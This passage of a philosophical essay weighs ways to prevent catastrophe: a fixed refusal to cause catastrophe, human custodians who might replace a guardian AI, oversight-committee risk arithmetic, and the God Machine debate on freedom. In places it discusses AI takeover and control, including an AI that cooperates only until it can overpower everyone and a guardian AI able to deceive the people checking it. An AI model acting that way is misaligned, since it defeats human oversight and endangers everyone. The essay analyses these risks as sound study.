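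How urgent this is depends on how soon values could become fixed. MacAskill expects the variance in the future's possible value to fall by about a third this century, which would leave most of the uncertainty in place. He expects most of that fall to come from causes other than human extinction or an AI takeover. This is his own judgement, and he says he is not confident that the events he describes will occur.

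### Fixing only the refusal to cause catastrophe

A society could fix a single value, the refusal to cause a catastrophe, and leave the rest open. Its descendants could then revise their views about religion, property or the good life without endangering everyone. Similarly, MacAskill's book argues that people may need to lock in some institutions and ideas to prevent a more thorough lock-in of values, which he calls the "lock-in paradox." Hanson replies that any central power strong enough to limit competition between values might end up freezing them. His objection is a good one against a world authority, but weaker against a refusal that each person holds individually.

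Someone unwilling to release a pathogen could still create a mind that would, or edit out her own unwillingness and then release one herself. So she would also have to refuse to remove that unwillingness or to create anyone without it.

The refusal would also need to be absolute. If it allowed exceptions to prevent something even worse, a fanatic who wanted to end all suffering could claim one. An absolute refusal might forbid the right choice in an emergency, for example if killing a billion people were the only way to save nine billion. But people are much more likely to believe wrongly that they face such an emergency than to actually face one, so this risk seems worth accepting.

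Changes in what a rule means are a harder problem. A man might always refuse to kill people but come to believe that software minds are not people, or that destroying them is harmless as long as backups exist. He could then wipe out billions without breaking the rule as he understood it. A permanent definition of a person would stop him, but it might also make a serious mistake permanent, since past societies often defined people too narrowly. It would be safer to start with a generous definition that includes every mind that might be conscious, and to let later generations widen it but never narrow it.

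Some commitments could have an expiry date. The contents of Forethought's *Better Futures*, the series that includes MacAskill's essay, list explicitly temporary commitments among the ways of keeping options open. An expiry date makes sense for a constitution or a treaty, but if a refusal to cause catastrophe lapsed for even a day, it would protect nobody that day.

Fixing this one refusal therefore seems much better than fixing everything. It would leave most moral progress possible, and because it would rarely get in people's way in everyday life, selection might not act strongly against it. But it would limit only what people were willing to do. Someone who sincerely refused to harm anyone could still skip the tests on her copies, and carefulness is hard to fix in advance because the precautions people need change with their technology.

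### Drift among the stars

Posthumans whose values had diverged could live around different stars. If weapons could not cross the space between them, a change in one settlement's values would not endanger the others. It could still be terrible for the people living there, as in Yudkowsky's example of a walled society that tortures its members.

Distance would also hide drift until it was too late to correct. Suppose a settlement 1,000 light years away contained the test-skippers described earlier, and its people copied themselves daily. The test-skippers could grow from one in a million to half the population in under four years. Observers on Earth would not see this for another 1,000 years, and any reply would take at least 1,000 more to arrive, leaving the settlement at least 2,000 years to change further.

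Bostrom proposes that a singleton could send out only colonists with a fundamental desire to obey its basic laws. One of those laws would require them to pass the same desire on to their offspring. As technology improved, they would have to test their offspring more strictly, so that the chance of a defector fell towards zero.

For this to work, the chance of failure must fall faster than the number of new settlements rises. Suppose the first new settlement has a one-in-a-million chance of going wrong at its founding. If the number of new settlements doubled each generation while the chance of failure in each one halved, every generation would add the same risk, and a failure would eventually be certain. But Bostrom notes that even expansion at the speed of light would increase resources only polynomially, so settlements could not keep doubling forever. If the number founded grew as the square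 of the number of generations, and the chance of failure still halved each time, the expected number of failures over all time would be only about 12 in a million. This calculation covers only the founding of each settlement and leaves out the thousands of years afterwards in which its people could learn, argue and edit themselves.

A race for unclaimed stars would make matters worse. Colonists who spent a century testing their successors would lose territory to those who left at once, so the people on the frontier might descend from a long line of the hastiest. Separation would at least limit the spread of some kinds of recklessness, because a settlement that destroyed itself before launching any ships would leave no descendants. On a single planet, it would have killed the careful people too. But separation would not eliminate settlements that were dangerous only to others, and these could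 go on founding more like themselves.

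## Could a few descendants take over the guardian's work?

It looks very hard to keep a whole civilization trustworthy for thousands of generations. A small group might be easier, because people could choose its members carefully, test them for decades and replace them often. The group could take over the guardian AI's work, and the AI could retire. The group would still guard everyone else, but its members would be humanity's own descendants.

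The objection that an enhanced police force would come too late is a reason to have an AI guardian first, but not to keep it permanently. If the AI is already keeping people safe, they can take a thousand years to prepare its successors.

### What the work involves

Custodians of the whole world would have to stop an attack while somebody was still preparing it, whereas ordinary police mostly arrive after a crime. In what Bostrom calls the "High-tech Panopticon", people wear "freedom tags", and software follows their hand movements and the objects nearby and alerts an officer to anything suspicious. The officer can ask the wearer for an explanation or a better view, and can send an inspector, a drone or an armed unit. People may take off the tag only where other sensors cover them, which includes most rooms and vehicles.

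Bostrom calculates that monitoring everyone would take less than 1 per cent of world output if the system cost about $140 per person per year. For eight billion people, that comes to about $1.1 trillion a year. He thinks the savings from reducing ordinary crime might more than cover it.

The number of officers depends on how often the software flags someone. Suppose it flags one person in a thousand each day, and an officer needs ten minutes to review each case. In a population of eight billion, the daily reviews would take about 1.3 million hours, a day's work for roughly 170,000 officers. If enhancement made the officers think a thousand times faster, 170 could do it.

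The officers would also have to understand what they saw. Bostrom suggests that the software could send an anonymised recording to 100 randomly chosen citizens, and pass it to the authorities if at least ten of them thought it needed investigation. Such a panel would be hard to bribe, but it would miss anything that ordinary people don't recognise. The chance of getting ten votes would be 99.8 per cent if one viewer in five could tell that a laboratory procedure was dangerous, but only about 3 per cent if one in twenty could. So the work needs experts, but someone who can recognise a new pathogen from a few minutes of laboratory work could probably make one.

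Governments can also be dangerous, so watching individuals would not be enough. Bostrom suggests that a global institution could prevent a first strike by ordering every state to dismantle its nuclear weapons, and that it might keep some itself in case a state tried to rearm. The people who held all these powers, whom we might call custodians, would have expert knowledge of pathogens, access to every home and perhaps the world's only nuclear arsenal.

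### The master who needs a master

Custodians would therefore be the sort of people a guardian is supposed to watch. Because there would be few of them, each could be less reliable than people would need to be in a world of home laboratories. But custodians would face temptations that other people don't. Most people have nothing to gain from a plague, whereas a custodian who threatened to release one might end up ruling the world.

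In 1784 the German philosopher Immanuel Kant described the same difficulty in ordinary government, in *Idea for a Universal History from a Cosmopolitan Point of View*. He argued that people who live together need a master, because each wants laws that bind everyone but exempts himself when he can. The master must also be human, so he needs a master too. Electing a group of rulers would not help, since each of them would also abuse his freedom with nobody above him. Kant concluded that a complete solution was impossible, because nobody can build anything perfectly straight from wood as crooked as human beings. He thought even a good attempt would need long experience, a correct idea of the constitution and the good will to accept it, and would come only after many failures.

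Kant's argument doesn't strictly apply to an AI guardian, though the people who designed it would be as flawed as anyone. It might not apply to posthumans either, if they were different enough from us. Kant also overstates his case when he says that a ruler with nobody above him will always abuse his position. George Washington gave up the command of a victorious army and later the presidency, when he could probably have kept either. And custodians don't have to be perfectly just to keep people safe. They could be vain, slow and unfair to one another, as long as they never caused a catastrophe or let one happen.

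Adding more masters would only partly help. If each layer of watchers caught 99 out of every 100 abuses by the officers it supervised, and three layers checked the most junior officers independently, only one in a million of those officers' abuses would get through. But however many layers there were, nobody would check the top one, which people would have most reason to fear because it would have the most power.

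### Setting custodians against one another

The American statesman James Madison, in *Federalist 51* (1788), defended a different arrangement, in which the watchers watch each other. He wrote that "ambition must be made to counteract ambition", meaning that each branch of government should have the legal means to resist the others, and its members should have personal reasons to use them. He also argued that the members of each branch should depend as little as possible on the other branches for their appointment or pay.

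This rule about appointments would matter a great deal for custodians, because a group that chose its own successors would tend to choose people who thought as it did, and after a few generations they might all share the same blind spots. But it is hard to say who else should choose them. If they were elected, custodians who could see into every home would know how to influence the vote, and if the old guardian AI appointed them, it would not really have retired.

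Rivalry protects well against a custodian who wants to rule, because his colleagues would lose what he gained, but it does much less against one who wants everybody dead. If each custodian could make the pathogen alone, eight rivals would be no help once the ninth had released it. So the system has to ensure that no single custodian can use its most dangerous powers. Bostrom describes a similar arrangement for surveillance, which he calls "structured transparency", in which several independent parties must give permission before the system will operate and each decision-maker sees only the information she needs. This could limit access to weapons and recordings, but an expert's knowledge of how to make a disease is harder to divide.

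Madison also treated the division of powers as an extra precaution. He thought the main control on a government was its dependence on the people. He warned that an authority independent of society gives only precarious protection, since it might side with an unjust majority or turn against everybody. A guardian AI would be such an authority, and so would custodians who no longer needed anyone's cooperation.

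Dictators today need thousands of soldiers and police, who can refuse to obey. Bostrom says a centralised AI police force could suppress resistance without them, which might free a ruler to kill much of his own population, though he adds that the same technology would often give the ruler less reason to do so. 170,000 ordinary officers could go on strike or tell their families what was happening, but 170 enhanced officers with an army of drones might not need to care what anyone thought. Enhancement makes the group small enough to choose carefully, but it also removes one of the oldest checks on power, the need for many people's cooperation.

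### The arithmetic of shared power

Suppose nine custodians serve ten-year terms, any five of them acting together can use the guardian's powers, and each has a 1 per cent chance of becoming corrupt during a term. If they become corrupt independently, the chance that at least five do so in the same term is the sum of C(9, k) × 0.01ᵏ × 0.99⁹⁻ᵏ for k from 5 to 9, where C(9, k) is the number of ways to pick k custodians out of nine. This comes to about 1.2 × 10⁻⁸, or one in 82 million, so the group would be far more reliable than any one custodian.

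The committee could also suffer a common-cause failure, in which one thing corrupts most of its members together, such as a flaw in the enhancement they all received or an argument that persuades them all. If the chance of this is 1 in 1,000 per term, the total risk of misuse per term is also about 1 in 1,000, more than 80,000 times the risk from independent corruption alone. Over 10,000 years, or a thousand terms, the committee would have only a 37 per cent chance of never misusing its powers. Making it larger would not help unless the new members were immune to whatever corrupted the others.

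Ordinary pressure can produce a figure of one in 1,000, though it may sound arbitrary. Suppose the nine custodians are incorruptible in normal times, but one term in twenty brings a crisis in which each independently has a 20 per cent chance of giving way. On average, each still becomes corrupt in only 1 per cent of terms. But the chance that five or more give way in a given term is about one in 1,000, because they are all vulnerable at the same time.

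In a real case that Bostrom mentions, the leaders of the August 1991 coup against Mikhail Gorbachev at one point had all three of the briefcases that controlled the Soviet Union's nuclear weapons. He also cites a claim by Daniel Ellsberg, a former nuclear war planner, that for much of the Cold War the United States delegated the authority to launch nuclear weapons several levels down its chain of command. Still more officers could physically launch them without having the authority. A committee of nine might likewise have many unofficial members, including the technicians who repaired its equipment.

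It is tempting to demand that more custodians agree before anyone can act. But the custodians also have to act when there is a real emergency. If each independently has a 10 per cent chance of being unreachable, mistaken or unwilling at that moment, the numbers are as follows:

| Custodians who must agree | Chance of misuse per term, if corruption is independent | Chance that too few act in an emergency |
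|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.6 per cent | 1 in a billion |
| 3 | 1 in 12,500 | 1 in 330,000 |
| 5 | 1 in 82 million | 1 in 1,100 |
| 7 | 1 in 2.8 trillion | 1 in 19 |
| 9 | 1 in a billion billion | 61 per cent |

The middle column overstates the benefit of high thresholds. With the common-cause failure included, requiring five custodians instead of three reduces the chance of misuse only from about 1.08 to 1.00 in 1,000, but makes a failure to act about 300 times more likely. If emergencies are at all frequent, that reduction isn't worth the added risk of inaction.

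A sensible system would require more custodians to agree before using more dangerous powers. One custodian could stop work in a laboratory for an hour, since a mistake would do little harm. Using force against a government might require five, and firing a nuclear weapon might require seven or more, even though they would then fail to agree in about one emergency in 19. But most of the custodians' effort should go into ensuring that no single event could corrupt them all. They could come from different societies, receive different enhancements and live far apart.

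### Choosing people who can bear power

Yudkowsky's explanation of why people abuse power suggests that trustworthy custodians would be hard to choose. He imagines four equally able candidates for chief of a tribe, twenty thousand years ago. The first admits to wanting the perks, so nobody supports him. The second wants to help the tribe but promises only to do as well as anyone else. The third sincerely wants to help and believes, wrongly, that he would do much better than the others. The fourth wants the perks and lies about how good she would be, but the tribe has evolved to detect lies. The third candidate wins. Evolution would therefore favour people who seek power while honestly thinking that they do it for everyone else, and neither an interview nor a perfect lie detector would screen them out.

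This story explains why the tendency might exist, but not how strong it is, which is also hard to measure from history. Many rulers have become tyrants, but most people who reach the top tried hard to get there, so their crimes may reflect the kind of person who seeks power more than what power does to people. Choosing custodians by lot would remove much of the problem if it lies with the people who seek power, but would achieve little if power corrupts nearly everyone who has it. In that case, short terms would be better.

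Short terms also have a disadvantage, because they spread dangerous knowledge to more people. Nine custodians serving ten-year terms would mean 9,000 people over 10,000 years, while one-year terms would mean 90,000. Each would leave office knowing how to recognise, and perhaps make, the worst weapons in existence. Posthumans might be able to delete this knowledge when they retired, but the rest of the world would need a way to check that they had.

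Custodians might also go wrong without becoming selfish. Wei Dai, in *Two Neglected Problems in Human-AI Safety*, compares human values to machine-learning systems, which often fail in situations unlike those they learned from, or when given inputs designed to fool them. He suggests that even AIs trying to help could give people so much power so quickly that their moral development could not keep up. Someone who is sincerely kind to her neighbours may still judge badly whether to disarm a continent, because she has never had to make such a decision.

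If this is right, the old guardian should not hand custodians all their powers on the first day. Yudkowsky once proposed a brake for self-improving AI that might also suit custodians. A program that usually made 1,000 improvements to itself a day would call its programmers and stop improving itself if it suddenly made 50,000. Custodians could similarly stop enhancing themselves until others had caught up with the changes. But those others would have to judge minds much cleverer than their own.

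### People compared with machines

An AI need not share humans' evolved instincts for seeking power. Yudkowsky argues that it would have no natural bias towards overestimating itself, and that its makers could reproduce human self-deception only by breeding AIs in a world of political rivalry, lies and lie detection. But AI systems now learn from enormous amounts of human writing, which is full of ambition and excuses for it, so they could pick up some of the same habits without evolving them. Posthumans, meanwhile, could edit out their inherited love of power. Both kinds of descendant should therefore be judged by how their minds work now.

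An AI could also become dangerous without any love of power. Yudkowsky observes that any sufficiently intelligent AI would cooperate with its rough equals, whether it wanted to help people, build a 200-foot cheesecake or exterminate humanity, because those equals would have things it wanted and could hurt it. It would lose this reason to cooperate once it could overpower everyone, so its good behaviour while weak is poor evidence of how it would act as a guardian.

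Humans have some advantages as custodians. Yudkowsky notes that real friends stay loyal even when loyalty no longer benefits them, and that human selfishness is also limited by other instincts that a simple selfish machine would lack. Disgust might also stop a custodian from killing a billion people, even if she found an apparently flawless argument for doing it. Enhancement could easily weaken this kind of reluctance, especially if its designers saw it as a failure to follow reasons.

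People who think an AI needs almost exactly the right goals before anyone can trust it with the future should hold custodians to the same standard. Two decent people can agree about nearly everything in ordinary life and still want completely different things done with a galaxy. But this worry is greater for a ruler who shapes the whole future than for a guardian who only prevents catastrophes, so the narrower role is safer whatever kind of mind fills it.

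A group of custodians could all fail from the same cause, whether they are AIs or people. Nine copies of one AI amount to a single custodian, since whatever fools one will fool them all. Nine people from different societies are less alike, but if they all need the same enhancement to do the work, it may remove much of that difference. Engineers could design several AIs separately, but the AIs might still have similar faults if they all learned from the same data.

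Nobody can yet put real numbers on these risks, but hypothetical ones show how to compare them. Suppose the AI guardian has a one-in-100,000 chance per year of failing catastrophically, or about one in 10,000 over ten years. If the nine custodians have a one-in-1,000 chance of misusing their power during a ten-year term, replacing the AI with them would make the risk ten times higher. If the AI's risk were instead one in 1,000 per year, or about one in 100 over ten years, the custodians would be ten times safer. A preference for being guarded by one's own kind might justify a slightly higher risk, but hardly one ten times higher.

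The most dangerous powers could require the agreement of both the human custodians and the AI, since humans and AIs probably go wrong for different reasons. If each side had a one-in-1,000 chance per term of misusing these powers, and the failures were independent, the chance that both failed in the same term would be one in a million. The true figure would be higher, because an AI clever enough to guard the world might be able to deceive the people checking it, and those people might tamper with the AI. Each side could also block the other in an emergency. If five of the nine custodians had to agree, and the AI also wrongly refused to act in one emergency in 1,000, the joint system would fail to respond in about one in 530. In exchange for that risk, the arrangement would prevent either side from seizing the world alone, but the AI would still do part of the guardian's job.

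## What would people lose by being guarded, or by becoming like the guardian?

People would lose some privacy and freedom even under a guardian that never failed or abused its power. It would have to know a great deal about everyone, and nobody could do the things it had decided to prevent. People could avoid these losses by becoming safe enough to do without a guardian, but they might have to give up part of their character.

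### The God Machine

Imagining a guardian that works perfectly helps show what is wrong with being guarded. Savulescu and Persson (2012) invented one in *Moral Enhancement, Freedom and the God Machine*, and Persson and Savulescu (2016) defend it against Harris in *Moral Bioenhancement, Freedom and Reason*.

The God Machine is a computer that monitors everything in every human mind and can alter it within nanoseconds. When someone is about to decide, or has just decided, to commit murder, torture or rape, the machine changes his mind or makes him forget the idea. A man on his way to poison his business partner loses the desire to do it and goes home believing that he has thought better of it. The machine ignores petty theft and tax evasion because its inventors think that interfering with a decision is bad in itself and justified only when it prevents something worse.

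They do not expect anyone to build it in the foreseeable future, if ever. They also do not call it moral enhancement, because it does not improve anyone's motives. The poisoner might form the same plan next week, so he is no more trustworthy than before.

A guardian that prevented only catastrophes would change far fewer decisions than the God Machine. It would have to stop about 8,000 people, by Bostrom's rough figure for the apocalyptic residual, whereas the God Machine would prevent several hundred thousand murders every year. Both would still have to read every mind to find the dangerous ones, so the narrower guardian would leave people freer but give them no more privacy.

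### The freedom to fall

Harris objects that people would lose the "freedom to fall". The phrase comes from Milton's *Paradise Lost*, where God says that he made man "sufficient to have stood, though free to fall". Pugh (2017) reports in *Moral Bio-enhancement, Freedom, Value and the Parity Principle* that Harris thinks autonomy and virtue both depend on this freedom. For Harris, being good means choosing, for a reason, not to do wrong, rather than merely happening not to do it.

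Persson and Savulescu reply with a case based on the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's work. A woman weighs the reasons and decides to do the right thing. Unknown to her, a mechanism in her brain would have forced that decision on her if she had been about to choose wrongly. She could not have decided otherwise, but the mechanism never intervened, and she acted for the same reasons as someone without it, so it is hard to see why she deserves less credit. Under the God Machine, most people would be in her position all their lives.

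This seems right about credit, but Harris says he cares about liberty, not praise. On Pugh's reading, Harris wants people's decisions to make a difference to the world. If a woman under the God Machine decides to spare her enemy, he lives, but he would have lived whatever she decided. Pugh suggests in reply that her decision still determines whether she spares him herself or the machine does it for her. He adds that a flourishing life may also require friends and good health, which other people's crimes can take away, so the machine might protect the kind of life Harris values.

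The machine also works without anyone noticing. According to *objections to the god machine thought experiment*, people seem unable to tell whether they or anyone else deserves praise for refraining from a terrible act. That would matter to people who hoped to outgrow their guardian. A slightly modified machine could tell people afterwards what it had done, so anyone who had never received such a message would know that it had never changed their mind.

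Harris compares the woman with the idle mechanism to a man in a room that he does not know is locked. The man is certainly not free to leave. Persson and Savulescu answer that he can still stay freely. If he could get up and try the door but doesn't because he wants to stay, it would be odd if his freedom in staying depended on a lock he had never checked.

Harris responds that people can lose something without ever discovering the loss. An official might secretly cancel the passport of someone who never travels again. A seriously ill patient might hoard painkillers in case she decides to end her life, and the God Machine might replace them with sugar pills. The machine might also delete Harris's knowledge of Italian while he slept, and he might die without trying to speak it again.

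He is surely right about these cases, but people have good reasons to want a passport or a second language, even if they never use them, and no such reason to want the ability to torture a stranger. Persson and Savulescu can accept that the machine takes something from everybody and still say that what it takes is worth almost nothing. The sugar pills are a harder case for them, because people disagree about whether suicide is wrong, and somebody would have to decide whether the machine should prevent it.

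Harris also fears that any machine clever enough for the job would think for itself. It might conclude that sight and sexual pleasure lead people into temptation, and arrange for all future children to be born without either, unaware of what they were missing.

He also complains that people could no longer learn from their moral mistakes. Persson and Savulescu reply that people could still learn from stealing small things and cheating on their taxes, and that some mistakes do too much harm to be worth learning from. They quote Ivan in Dostoevsky's *The Brothers Karamazov*, who describes how a couple abused their little daughter and asks why anyone should know good and evil if it takes such suffering. Their reply is even stronger for the worst catastrophes, since a species that killed itself would learn nothing.

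Ivan complains on behalf of the victim, and the best argument for the machine is that it would leave so few victims. Savulescu and Persson, quoted by Specker and colleagues, note that the law already forbids serious crime. They say that if making it impossible is a loss, the absence of victims outweighs it. The philosopher David DeGrazia likewise thinks that moral behaviour is extremely important no matter how free it is. Bronstein asks whether moral perfection is worth the loss of autonomy, but the God Machine does not aim at perfection and would still let people lie, cheat and neglect their parents. Murder takes away all of the victim's freedom, so even someone who valued only freedom might want the machine.

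### Little Alex

In *Is It Desirable to Be Able to Do the Undesirable* (2017), the philosopher Michael Hauskeller argues that the bad can sometimes be better than the good. His "Little Alex problem" is named after the violent young man in Anthony Burgess's novel *A Clockwork Orange*. Alex undergoes a therapy that makes him feel sick whenever he begins to form a violent intention, and the prison chaplain objects that it has taken away his power to choose. Pugh thinks the chaplain is mistaken, because Alex can still choose violence but cannot carry it out. The God Machine goes further by changing the choice itself.

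Hauskeller worries that people who engineer how others think and feel gain control over them and use them as a means to moral behaviour. People who lived like this might stop seeing one another as free and equal, and he thinks morality depends on seeing one another that way. That would explain why this freedom could matter more than preventing serious harm.

Pugh suspects that the argument proves too much. A naval prison once painted its holding cells Baker-Miller pink, after studies suggested that the colour reduced aggression, and violent confrontations fell. If changing people's moods without reasoning with them undermines morality, then so does the pink paint. Opponents of the God Machine need a freedom that is valuable enough to outweigh the harm to victims, but not so valuable that repainting a cell would be seriously wrong.

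In *Moral Enhancement and Moral Freedom* (2018), the philosopher John Danaher argues that moral freedom is probably an "axiological catalyst", which makes good deeds better and bad deeds worse, rather than something good in itself.

Suppose that acting freely doubles the value of a good deed and the badness of a bad one, and that a society's deeds, before that doubling, amount to 100 units of good and 10 of grave harm. If everyone is free, the total is 2 × (100 − 10), or 180. If the God Machine prevents the grave harm and leaves the good deeds free, the total rises to 200. The machine makes things worse only if its presence also makes ordinary good deeds unfree, which lowers the total to 100. If the harm were instead a catastrophe of 1,000 units, the free society's total would be −1,800, so even a wholly unfree society would be better.

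On Danaher's view, then, the freedom to cause a catastrophe is the freedom least worth protecting. A defender of Hauskeller could answer that people also lose something good when they no longer have terrible temptations to resist. But few people are ever seriously tempted to kill billions, so few would lose the chance to resist that temptation.

### Who would govern the machine?

Harris says living under the God Machine would be like selling oneself into slavery. Persson and Savulescu think it would be more like accepting a country's laws, which restrict people without enslaving them. They admit the machine goes further, because people can break a law and take the punishment, but could not commit the acts the machine blocks.

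Sparrow has a better version of the objection, based on the philosopher Philip Pettit's idea of freedom as non-domination. On Pettit's view, a slave with a kind master is unfree even if the master never interferes, because the master could interfere whenever he liked. The God Machine would likewise make people unfree even if it never had to change their minds.

How much a guardian dominates people depends on what it could do if its rules changed. Nobody feels enslaved by the physics that makes it impossible to build a nuclear bomb from glass and a battery, because no one can use that physics to impose anything else. But a machine that can rewrite any thought could impose anything, and only its rules prevent it. A guardian that could seize pathogens but not alter minds would dominate people less, though it would have to catch attackers after an attack was already under way.

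Harris also asked who would regulate, challenge or review the machine. Persson and Savulescu suggest that a democratically elected assembly could review it regularly and decide borderline cases. If people began to commit some permitted act more often, the case for preventing it would grow. But some acts, such as killing and torturing innocent people without their consent, would be permanently blacklisted, and others would be permanently whitelisted. If the assembly's members were about to remove an act from either list, the machine would stop them. Persson and Savulescu defend this limit on democracy by saying that Germany elected Hitler in 1933.

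The example is imprecise, and it shows a gap in the proposal. Hitler was appointed chancellor when his party was the largest in parliament but had no majority. In March 1933, parliament voted to let him make laws without it. The vote did not require members to decide to kill anyone, so a machine that protected only the two lists would probably have allowed it and stepped in only when the murders began.

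The assembly would govern everyday questions, but the people who first wrote the permanent lists would govern everything on them forever, because no later majority could overrule them. The machine would share their power if it had to interpret what they wrote. Suppose an assembly in 2300 wants to stop treating the deletion of a software mind as killing, as long as a backup exists. Its members might call this a clarification, while their opponents might call it a licence for murder. If the machine decides who is right, it has more power than any supreme court, because it can also change the minds of those who disagree.

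The assembly's review would not be worth much either. Germany's constitution puts human dignity beyond amendment, but a German who thinks this is a mistake can say so and know that nobody has altered her opinion. The machine could make a member of the assembly lose interest in changing the list, and she might believe that her colleagues had persuaded her. If the machine developed a fault, it could also make its inspectors feel satisfied.

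The machine would do better to leave the members' minds alone and openly refuse to carry out the vote, like Yudkowsky's Sysop returning an error message. The members would then know what they could not decide, and could keep objecting to that limit. Exempting them from the machine altogether would allow a more honest review, but they would then have to be as trustworthy as human custodians.

People would also lose privacy, a loss that Persson and Savulescu largely dismiss. They point out that billions of people are comfortable with a God who knows their every thought, and claim that nobody ever complains that he violates their privacy. But a character in Nietzsche's *Thus Spoke Zarathustra*, the "ugliest man", killed God because he could not bear to have such a witness. Believers also trust God not to pass on what he knows, and many people who confess their sins to a priest would hate their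 employer to find out. The God Machine might keep secrets just as well, but an assembly could hardly review its decisions without seeing some of the thoughts that led to them.

### Acquiring the guardian's character

People who wanted to escape being guarded might try to acquire the qualities that make a guardian safe. A guardian would have to be constantly vigilant, impartial between friends and strangers, fixed in its commitments, open to inspection, and not very susceptible to anger or despair. These qualities are excellent in a guard, but they could do a lot of damage to ordinary life.

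Vigilance would strain friendships. If a man searched his friends' bags every time they came to dinner, they would soon stop coming, however politely he did it, because part of being someone's friend is trusting them without checking. He might also examine each of his own impulses before acting on it. That would make him safer, but he would seldom be spontaneous and would probably find it hard to joke.

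An impartial guardian has to stop its friends as readily as anyone else. Some people have done this and still loved the person they stopped. Ted Kaczynski, the Unabomber, killed three people with home-made bombs before the FBI arrested him in 1996. His brother David had recognised his writing and told the authorities, and he then fought to save Ted from the death penalty. David was impartial only about whether his brother should be free to kill. Somebody who was impartial about everything would care no more about her own child's birthday than about a stranger's.

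Commitments that nobody can change need not rule out dissent if the only fixed one is the refusal to cause a catastrophe. Most parents could not bring themselves to kill their children, and they don't experience this as a restriction. The greater danger is to personal identity. If a furious revolutionary were given a treatment and woke up with a settled horror of violence, her old comrades might feel that she had died and someone else had her memories. If she had come to the same view over twenty years, for reasons she understood, she would probably see the change as growing up. The danger doesn't arise for someone born with that horror, who would have no earlier self to lose.

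Opening minds to inspection threatens privacy and dissent. If anybody could look into a woman's mind to check that she was harmless, they might also find out that she despised the government or had lost her faith. A narrower test would reveal only whether she would cause a catastrophe, as a breath test shows how much a driver has drunk but not who he was drinking with. But the test might have to examine her whole mind to find that out, so people would need to be sure that it kept no other information about her.

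Losing the capacity for anger and despair might be the most damaging change. In a passage from *The Value of Life* (1985) that he quotes in his 2016 reply, Harris describes the fear that removing aggression would also destroy the basis of better emotions such as love. He asks what love would be like without some aggression towards anything that would destroy the people one loves. Anger also drives people to protest when a government mistreats them, so a population without it would be safe from its own rage but easy to oppress. Someone who could not despair might never fully grieve for a dead child.

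A more careful change would leave these feelings alone and stop them from leading to mass murder. Harris's book suggests another way to limit the damage. He imagined an all-female society as a way to reduce violence, and said it would have one advantage over redesigned humans, because we already know what women are like. Engineers could similarly copy the character of people who are already gentle and have close friends, quick tempers and untidy lives. Many people alive today would probably never release a plague, and they are nothing like guardians.

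Nobody knows, however, whether such people are reliable enough. If everyone has the weapon, the standard is so strict that people with ordinary temperaments may not be able to meet it. The closer they have to come to it, the more of their ordinary character they may have to give up.

People who only have to restrain themselves don't need all of a guardian's traits. A woman doesn't have to search her guests or be ready to report her brother if everyone else is as safe as she is. She needs a firm refusal, a temper that never overrides it, and careful habits around dangerous things. Mainly those who guard other people would need to be vigilant towards them and impartial between them.

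### Acquiring the guardian's powers

A person who had a guardian's character without its powers would be harmless, but she couldn't stop anyone else from doing harm. Gaining the powers would take something from her even if her character stayed the same. If she thought a thousand times faster than her old friends, a ten-minute conversation with one of them would feel to her like a week, and she could hardly share a life with them, even if she still loved them.

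The philosopher Nicholas Agar thinks a great increase in mental powers could do something worse by making ordinary people count for less. Agar (2012), in *Why is it possible to enhance moral status*, argues that there could be "post-persons", beings with a higher moral status than persons. Moral status is how much a being counts morally in its own right, compared with others. A sheep counts for less than a person, but it would count for as much if engineers gave it a human mind.

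Allen Buchanan thinks that no being can have a higher moral status than a person. He treats personhood as a threshold, passed by anyone who can reason about what to do, hold others to account and be held to account by them. Reasoning better than that doesn't raise a person's status. Agar replies that some thresholds have others above them. A language school may put students of different abilities in the same intermediate class, but a student who is much better than all of them belongs in the advanced one. Likewise, the differences between human beings might be too small to affect their moral status, while a much larger difference might affect it.

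Agar admits that nobody can say what special capacity a post-person would have, but he thinks we should expect this, because people who could fully understand a higher kind of reasoning could also do it, and would be post-persons themselves. He argues from the cases we know: rocks have no moral status, sheep have some, and persons have more. Since practical reasoning could seemingly improve without limit, he thinks it would be surprising if persons had the highest moral status possible.

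Three cases are weak evidence. The steps from rocks to sheep and from sheep to persons each added a new kind of ability, first feeling and then reasoning, so they do not show that more of the same ability would raise anyone's status. But Agar could say that post-persons might also have a new kind of ability, and that we would be poorly placed to recognize it.

If Agar is right, perfectly moral descendants could do terrible things to ordinary people. Many philosophers think it permissible to kill a few people in a supreme emergency, such as sacrificing some workers at a nuclear power plant to save a town. It does not seem permissible to kill people merely to provide great benefits for others, which Agar calls a "supreme opportunity". He suspects that this protection depends on no other beings having a higher moral status than persons. People perform lethal experiments on rhesus monkeys to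 find treatments for Parkinson's disease, and would not give a monkey an expensive new treatment before every human patient had received it. Post-persons might be entitled to treat us the same way.

Agar therefore concludes that it would be wrong to risk creating them. Their needs would take precedence over ours, and nobody is obliged to create such beings.

Thomas Douglas, in *The Harms of Status Enhancement Could Be Compensated or Outweighed* (2012), agrees that post-persons may be possible but rejects this conclusion. He points out that Agar assumes post-persons would never mistreat us, yet predicts their behaviour from the way people treat monkeys, which is often mistreatment. A fairer comparison would be a world where people treated animals only as morality allows, and it isn't clear that the existence of people would make monkeys worse off there. Douglas also imagines an observer who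 can add people to a world of only animals. The animals would suffer as a result, but the people would often live rich and fulfilling lives, so adding them might not be wrong. And if existing people became post-persons without losing their identity, they would gain, because sacrificing them would be harder to justify.

Persson also accepts that post-persons are possible, and objects in *Is Agar biased against ‘post-persons’?* (2013) that Agar's argument is biased in favour of ordinary persons. The objection is fair if the question is what would be best for everyone, including beings who do not exist yet. But when ordinary people are deciding whether to let a few of their descendants become far greater than the rest, they are entitled to ask what would happen to those left behind.

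They would also find it hard to check the answer. Agar thinks we should defer to cleverer beings' sincere views about moral status, as weaker students of mathematics defer to better ones. But people who could not follow the reasoning could not tell whether a post-person was sincere or had found an excuse to exploit them. They would be safer if the post-persons' refusal to kill covered every mind that might be conscious, whatever its status, and could not be changed. A post-person might find this rule as foolish as many scientists now find a ban on all animal experiments, but she would still have to obey it.

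### Living beside a greater mind

Even post-persons who never harmed anybody might make other people's lives seem less important. In *Amputation of Destiny*, Yudkowsky discusses the Culture, a civilization in Iain M. Banks's novels. Its citizens live for about 400 years in perfect health, and superintelligent "Minds" run their ships and cities and help them get whatever they want. Yudkowsky objects that the Minds take over the role of main character, whereas the usual complaint is that they meddle with people. He compares them to the lion Aslan in C. S. Lewis's Narnia stories, who could have defeated the White Witch without the children's help.

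He asks whether people wouldn't rather live without the Minds if they could have the same health, wealth and freedom. He would like existing people to grow into Minds themselves, at a pace that makes for a good life, and then decide what sort of galaxy to create. Until then, he thinks a superintelligence should, if possible, not be conscious, partly so that nobody decides for everyone else to create a new main character.

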